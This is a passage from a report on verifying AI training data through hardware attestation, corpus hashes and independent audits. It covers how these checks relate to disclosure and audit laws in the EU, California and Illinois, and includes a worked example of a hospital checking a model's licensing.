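| Proof of pretraining (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | the proof system is secure and the network taps are honest | estimated 2–10% | none | hashes, number of layers, approximate size | in challenged steps, if someone builds it |

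TEE attestation and memorisation tests can each detect problems that the other misses. A measured program can detect an undeclared record, and a memorisation test on the checkpoints before and after D3 would reveal a program that hashed the shard but gave its records an importance of zero. The test needs no special hardware, so the auditor can run it cheaply on its own machines.

A developer could also run the Training Witnesses recording program inside a TEE. Hardware isolation, rather than obfuscation, would then protect the program's keys, and this protection is stronger against an attacker who controls only the software. The replays would still need a protected GPU, because an altered GPU could detect a replay and return the expected answer. The combination gives no protection if the attacker breaks the hardware's security, because they could then forge both the quote and the tape.

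To guard against broken hardware, the auditor should retrain randomly chosen stretches of the run on machines it controls. The signed checkpoint records described earlier fix the start and end of each stretch, and the auditor should choose stretches only after those records are in a public log. A developer that secretly trained on D5 and forged its quotes would then also have to supply checkpoints that the declared corpus could produce. Retraining 1% of the stretches adds about 1% to the total compute, though the auditor needs access to the data. A 1% sample will probably miss an addition confined to one stretch, but the TEE would detect it if the hardware was sound. To escape both checks, the developer would have to break the hardware and keep D5 out of nearly all the stretches.

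A proof of fine-tuning can also extend an attested training run. It would start from the weights with hash `h_base`, which the training receipt R3 links to the corpus. If researchers later break the TEE, the developer loses its evidence that the base model was trained on the corpus but can still prove how it fine-tuned that model.

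## Using the evidence in audits and under disclosure laws

Attested training takes extra work, and most developers will do it only if a customer or regulator wants the result. Some buyers already want facts about training data. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue that companies using AI hiring tools can't assess their legal exposure without knowing something about the training data. According to Aguirre and Millet, the US Army asked industry in November 2023 for information about an AI bill of materials, a document that records a model's origin and characteristics. The EU and California now require developers to describe their training data, but not to prove that the description is true.

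### What the disclosure laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including providers of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not documents that a service fetches while answering, unless the model learns from them.

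The template accepts broad answers. The provider gives the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It names the large public datasets it used and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. For commercially licensed data, it states only that it has licences and what type of content they cover. If shard D2 in the running example and the undeclared shard D5 were both licensed text, adding D5 wouldn't change either answer about licensed data.

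The template has no field for a corpus hash, but providers may add details in the comment boxes, such as `h_corpus` and a link to the manifest. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these rules, may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and request corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2026, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. However, the notice rules out checks on whether a provider used specific content, so a novelist can't find out from the Office whether a model was trained on her book. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

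California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal data, and when the developer first used them. Developers may give dataset sizes as ranges. The law doesn't require a hash, a proof or an audit. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the law also has no enforcement clause of its own, so the state's attorney general has to use the Unfair Competition Law.

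In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the AI company xAI challenges it in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the disclosures help the public decide whether to use a model. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's argument too general, Mondaq reports. A panel of appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had still not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

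### What attestation would add to a summary

Receipts could support many of the statements in these summaries and make omissions harder to hide, though some statements would still depend on human judgement.

| Statement in the summary | Evidence that could support it | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The text amounts to 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | a count by the attested tokenising program | the hardware and the code review |
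| The corpus includes public dataset X | X's published hash among the inputs of an attested step | the publisher's description of X |
| The developer had licences for the data | a certifier's signed statement that contains `h_corpus` | the certifier's judgement |
| Training first used the data in March | a log timestamp that the program read at the start | the absence of earlier, unrecorded runs |
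| Model M wrote the synthetic data | a receipt with M's hash as an input | M's own training data |

A program inside a TEE could produce parts of the summary. To list the most-used domains, it would read the private corpus, add up the text from each domain, and sign the list together with `h_corpus`. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system of this kind. An SGX enclave starts a confidential virtual machine, which runs a public measuring program on the owner's private data. The enclave then signs a certificate containing the result and the hashes of the program, inputs and outputs. Buyers and auditors can check the certificate later without seeing the data. The paper leaves attacks on the TEE out of scope, so the developer shouldn't run the service on machines it controls. Readers also need the training receipt to connect the list to a model.

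### The new audit laws

Illinois has gone beyond disclosure by requiring audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. From 1 January 2028 at the earliest, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. They must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's findings. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift away from relying on developers' own documents.

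The duties that Levi and colleagues describe concern catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, and don't include a check of training data. Receipts could still help these auditors. Developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, and an auditor could compare hashes to confirm that the developer released the same weights it tested.

California passed two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, unregistered auditors may not offer or carry out a "covered AI audit". The law's definition of that term will determine whether a check of training data needs a registered auditor. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reports.

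As of late 2026, the EU and California require developers to disclose information about training data but don't require independent proof of it, while Illinois requires independent audits that focus on other risks. A developer that wants an auditor to check its corpus claim has to arrange this itself.

### Dividing the work

An audit of the corpus claim involves several jobs that the developer shouldn't do alone.

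| Job | Who could do it | Risk if the developer does it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference values | chip makers for firmware, independent reviewers for training images | it approves an image that hides D5 |
| Review the training code | specialists under a confidentiality agreement | nobody notices code that ignores some records |
| Hold a confidential corpus | an escrow agent or the auditor | it deletes the files when a dispute begins |
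| Run the log | an independent operator, with outside witnesses | it shows different histories to different people |
| Act on a failed check | a regulator or a customer | nothing happens |

Reference values must remain available for years, because a verifier may examine a run long after the developer has replaced the program. The reviewers should record when they approved each image and whether they later withdrew approval. An escrow agent should recompute `h_corpus` before accepting the files, because it could otherwise store the wrong corpus for years. To reduce the risk of a leak, the agent can store an encrypted copy while another party keeps the key.

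The auditor must also be independent of the developer. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and from taking on audits where they have a conflict of interest. Under the Illinois law, the developer still chooses its own auditor. For the corpus claim, a firm that approved the training image shouldn't also audit that approval.

None of the laws described above sets a penalty for a mismatched hash. A regulator could use the mismatch as evidence that a published summary was false, but a customer needs a contract that spells out its rights. The contract could let the customer cancel after a failed check and give the developer 30 days to supply evidence for any check the verifier couldn't complete.

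### An auditor with the corpus and a customer without it

Suppose a hospital wants a model whose developer had permission to use all the training text. The corpus is private. Shard D1 contains out-of-copyright books, D2 and D3 come from two publishers under contract, and D4 contains two million openly licensed web pages. The developer gives an auditor the shards, the manifest, the instruction set and the contracts.

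1. It computes the corpus hash and compares it with the `h_corpus` that the developer logged before training.
2. It checks the publication dates in D1. It also confirms that the contracts for D2 and D3 allow commercial training and cover the works in those shards.
3. It reads 3,000 randomly chosen pages from D4 and finds a valid licence for each. This gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the pages, or 2,000, lack one.
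4. It checks the rights to the instruction set and computes `h_instr`.
5. It carries out the thirteen checks on the receipts and hardware evidence, relying on an independent reviewer's approval of the training code.
6. It signs the results of those checks and a separate certificate for the licences:

`Sign_auditor("licensed for commercial training", h_corpus, h_instr, method, date, expiry)`

The hospital receives the weights, the receipts and both signed documents. It can check them without seeing any of the training text:

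1. It hashes the downloaded file and finds the same value, `h_release`, in R6.
2. It follows the matching hashes from R6 through R4 and R3 to R2, where it finds `h_corpus`. R4 also lists `h_instr`.
3. It checks the auditor's signatures with a public key that didn't come from the developer, and compares the two hashes with those in the certificate.
4. It confirms that the certificate hasn't expired and that the auditor hasn't withdrawn it.

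The hospital relies on the auditor's judgement about the licences. It could repeat most of the hardware checks itself, because they don't require access to the corpus.

If the developer had added D5 after the audit and declared it, R2 would list a different corpus hash and the hospital would notice the mismatch. An ordinary letter stating that "the training data is licensed" would look the same whether or not D5 had been added. If the certificate left out `h_instr`, the hospital would know nothing about the rights to the fine-tuning data.

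The certificate can also turn out to be wrong. Suppose the publisher of D3 later admits that it never owned half the works it licensed. The auditor withdraws the certificate, and anyone with the receipts can search them for `h_corpus` to find the models trained on that corpus. But the hospital's model was already trained on the disputed works, so the developer would have to obtain the missing licences or train a replacement.

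### Evidence between governments

Governments that don't trust one another would need stronger evidence than the hospital would. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that international agreements are usually credible only if countries can check compliance. Nuclear safeguards combine records of nuclear material with inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses declarations and routine inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that a method for checking AI training must exist before governments start negotiating.

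They object to using trusted hardware for this because it depends on a few chip makers, as discussed above, and because new chips built specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. Open designs could reduce the dependence but would take even longer, because countries would first have to agree on the design.

Their alternative is the proof system described earlier. They propose two ways for the auditor to record network traffic. A network card that attests to its own software works with existing computing clusters, but a well-resourced opponent might tamper with the card's software or supply chain. A separate device owned by the auditor is more secure, and they consider it necessary against such opponents. Governments would therefore have to let foreign auditors install equipment in their data centres.

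Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues first propose checking how much computation a run used, which doesn't require looking at the corpus. Their design is also meant to support claims about data filters. An agreement might ban training on certain data about dangerous pathogens. A proof could show that a declared run complied, but a government could break the agreement in a data centre that the other side doesn't know about. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of undeclared work through environmental sampling, which has been part of nuclear safeguards since 1997, but inspectors couldn't use a corpus hash to find a secret training run in a similar way. The proof system is also years away.

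### Adoption so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have posted the summaries that AB 2013 requires, according to Mondaq. However, none of the systems described here has attested the pretraining of a released commercial model.

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is the largest model that any of these systems trained from scratch with hardware-measured data. Judging by its running time, PAL*M's GPT-2 run read about 560,000 records of 1,024 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed about 4 × 10^17 operations. The Illinois law applies only above 10^26 operations, more than 200 million times as many.

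### Whether the law should require attestation

Aguirre and Millet argue that without technical evidence, many transparency rules amount to declarations that regulators can't properly enforce. They add that competition gives developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model. Requiring technical evidence would also help honest developers, whose summaries currently look the same as dishonest ones.

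Akkus and Rimac expect automated certificates to make auditing fast and cheap, because human auditors are slow, expensive and prone to error. That is plausible for counting records or comparing hashes, but a person still has to read the contracts and the training code.

Those tasks could make a legal requirement much harder on small developers. If a code review and an audit cost $200,000 regardless of the model's size, they would roughly triple the total for Open-1B, which cost about $96,000 to train. They would add 0.2% to the cost of a $100 million run.

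Legislators could exempt small developers, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold, but the requirement would then apply mainly to the large developers that existing prototypes can't serve.

Attestation could also make weak claims look stronger, since valid evidence doesn't show that the data is lawful or accurate. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that the public learned of child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because outside researchers could examine it. If regulators accepted an attested hash instead of access to the data, such discoveries would become less likely. A law that gave developers legal protection for a valid quote would also reward forgery, which is a realistic risk when developers control their own hardware.

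A more modest requirement, practical now, would be for developers to publish a corpus hash before training and keep the files while the model is in use. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a processor core could hash in about 17 hours at one gigabyte per second. Even without attested training, the hash would stop the developer from substituting a cleaner corpus in a later dispute. Regulators could then ask for attested evidence from developers that advertise a specific claim, such as training only on licensed text, and extend the rule once somebody has shown that attestation works on large clusters. MLex (2026) describes California's laws as a first step towards further auditing requirements. The first audits in Illinois aren't due until 2028, which leaves some time to test attested training on larger models before legislators decide whether to require it.
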